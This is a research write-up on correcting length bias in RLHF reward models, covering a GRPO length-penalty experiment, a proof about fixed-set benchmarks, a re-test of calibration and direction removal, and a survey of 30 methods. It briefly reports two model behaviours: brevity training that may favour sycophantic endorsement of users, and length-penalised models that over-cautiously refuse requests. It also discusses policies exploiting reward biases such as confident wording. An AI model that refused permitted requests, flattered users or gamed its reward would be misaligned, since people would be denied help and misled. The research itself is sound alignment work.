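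The strength of the penalty mattered. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and without a penalty they were only 12 tokens longer than before training, so there was little excess length to remove. With $\lambda$ at 4, length returned to about its original level, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The clear damage came at $\lambda = 8$, where answers were 11% shorter than the original model's, though the 95% interval for accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and four seeds, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of damage but not how often it does.

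Other features of answers could change with length too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight assistants to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the assistant and the post. Training for brevity could therefore favour flattery. However, the GRPO models showed no clear change in how often they abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

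Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who used a length penalty with PPO on three other models. Judged quality still declined late in training, this time because the models were overly cautious and refused requests. Miao and colleagues illustrated this with examples but did not measure it against training without the penalty.

### Why scores on a fixed set of answers are not enough

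Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably show whether the correction removed the bias, moved it, or overcorrected it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The effect of a correction on a policy depends on how length correlates with other features in the starting model's answers, and the fixed set may not have the same correlations.

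Their proof uses a simplified case, in which three numbers describe each answer. Call them length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed set, the three numbers are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. In the starting model's answers, they follow a normal distribution with covariances $\Sigma$. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective then implies that the correction changes the trained policy's average for feature $j$ by

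$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{\text{length},\,j}}{\beta}$$

Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises confidence if they tend to express more doubt. The table shows four starting models, with $\beta$ and every feature's standard deviation set to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
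|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed answers are the same in every row, so the scores on those answers are too. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. The proof counts this as a moved bias because its definition includes any change in an irrelevant feature, even a reduction, which is broader than the ordinary meaning. The table uses a negative correlation instead, so confidence rises, and the argument still holds.

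Measures based on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the reward. If a correction halves every reward, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order, but the effect on training is the same as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less.

The theorem shows only that a score on fixed answers cannot settle the matter for every starting model, so benchmarks can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. If the fixed answers come from the starting model, a tester can also reweight them to estimate what the trained policy would write, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

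Distinguishing the outcomes requires training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their answers. Best-of-N sampling can substitute for training and takes less compute. The comparison must measure both true quality and the other features that should not affect the reward. If quality improves and those features stay the same, the correction worked. If quality falls and they stay the same, it overcorrected. If one of them changes and quality does not improve, the bias has moved to that feature.

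Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in two or more starting models from different families. Repeating the test with weaker corrections can show why a correction overshot. If a weaker version does better than no correction, the original was too strong, but if none does, the correction removed something useful.

True quality is the hardest of these to measure. TriviaQA questions have known answers, but requests for advice usually don't. An AI judge that also favors confident wording could rate a shift in bias toward that wording as an improvement. The comparison also can't rule out changes in features that nobody measured.

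### A re-test of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied two corrections to the same five reward models: calibration, which subtracts a fitted length curve from the scores, and direction removal, which edits the reward model's internal state. Each model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model.

When all AlpacaEval answers were pooled, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation's average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on mathematics problems.

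The two measures can diverge because the curve combines differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Suppose answers get higher rewards on prompts that need long answers, but length is unrelated to reward among answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve still slopes upwards, so subtracting it penalises the longer answers to every prompt.

The table first shows correlations among AlpacaEval answers to the same prompt, then length-controlled win rates against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked.

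| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
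| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a slight preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models, but the effects were small. At a correlation of −0.228, length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in reward, and win rates with calibration stayed within two points of 50%. The largest loss was in mathematics, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

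Even the correlation among answers to one prompt predicted quality poorly. Direction removal brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest new bias, yet that model's win rate rose slightly.

Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who worked on the re-test, also developed direction removal. The re-test used calibration at one standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, as calibration's developers had done. The small gain from direction removal in mathematics came entirely from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

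Calibration looks better in tests of trained policies. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports higher length-controlled win rates for all four pairings of language model and reward model it tested. Lamparth and colleagues put the gains over training on uncorrected rewards at about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* also found that calibration helped most when the reward model was strongly biased. Most of the newer models in the re-test had little length bias among answers to the same prompt, so an error in the curve could easily be larger than the bias the curve was meant to remove.

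### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to confirm that the correction had removed the bias. Five had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better answers from the policy but did not check enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature. The remaining 13 did not separately measure how the correction changed the quality of the policy's answers.

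This standard is demanding, and missing it does not mean that a method failed. The evidence against the five methods is also uneven. For calibration and direction removal, it comes from the re-test. For R-DPO, it is a drop in win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45% in one setting. Park and colleagues called that difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 comparisons per model, 11 points is about two and a half standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' estimate, although each setting had only one training run.

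The reported gains are often much larger than the losses in the re-test. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* trains the reward model on added pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. According to the survey, this raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened its answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small model to learn how reward varies with length instead of assuming the relationship is linear. It raised length-controlled win rates and shortened answers in all seven settings, which covered best-of-N and three training methods. RRM, which adds pairs with answers taken from other prompts, raised the win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and also shortened answers.

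Most of these results have no error estimates, and the first and third each come from a single model family. The AI judge could also be rewarding greater confidence, but none of the 30 papers measured confidence in the policy's answers. *ODIN* reported a stable MMLU score, but that does not rule out the kind of damage found in the GRPO experiment, where MMLU did not change either.

Some other measurements are more reassuring. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also reports higher scores on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed its instructions and a confident tone doesn't raise the score. With Crome, which trains on rewritten answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one percentage point. These results don't rule out overconfidence, but they make a large hidden drawback less likely.

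Attempts to replicate ODIN have given mixed results. College students preferred the answers of ODIN's policies at equal average length, while Bu and colleagues found them nearly tied with the standard policy's longer answers. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* reports a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% without correction. ODIN's rate was also below the SFT model's 17.0%, so the training run may have failed.

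In the two clearest cases of harm to a trained policy, length correction made answers shorter than the starting model's, by 37% with length balancing on WebGPT and by 11% with the strongest GRPO penalty. Corrections that kept answers near their original length, such as the milder GRPO penalty and calibration in the tests by Shinoda and colleagues, caused no clear loss of quality. The starting model's length is not necessarily ideal, but a policy whose answers fall well below it needs checking for lost accuracy as well as lost detail.
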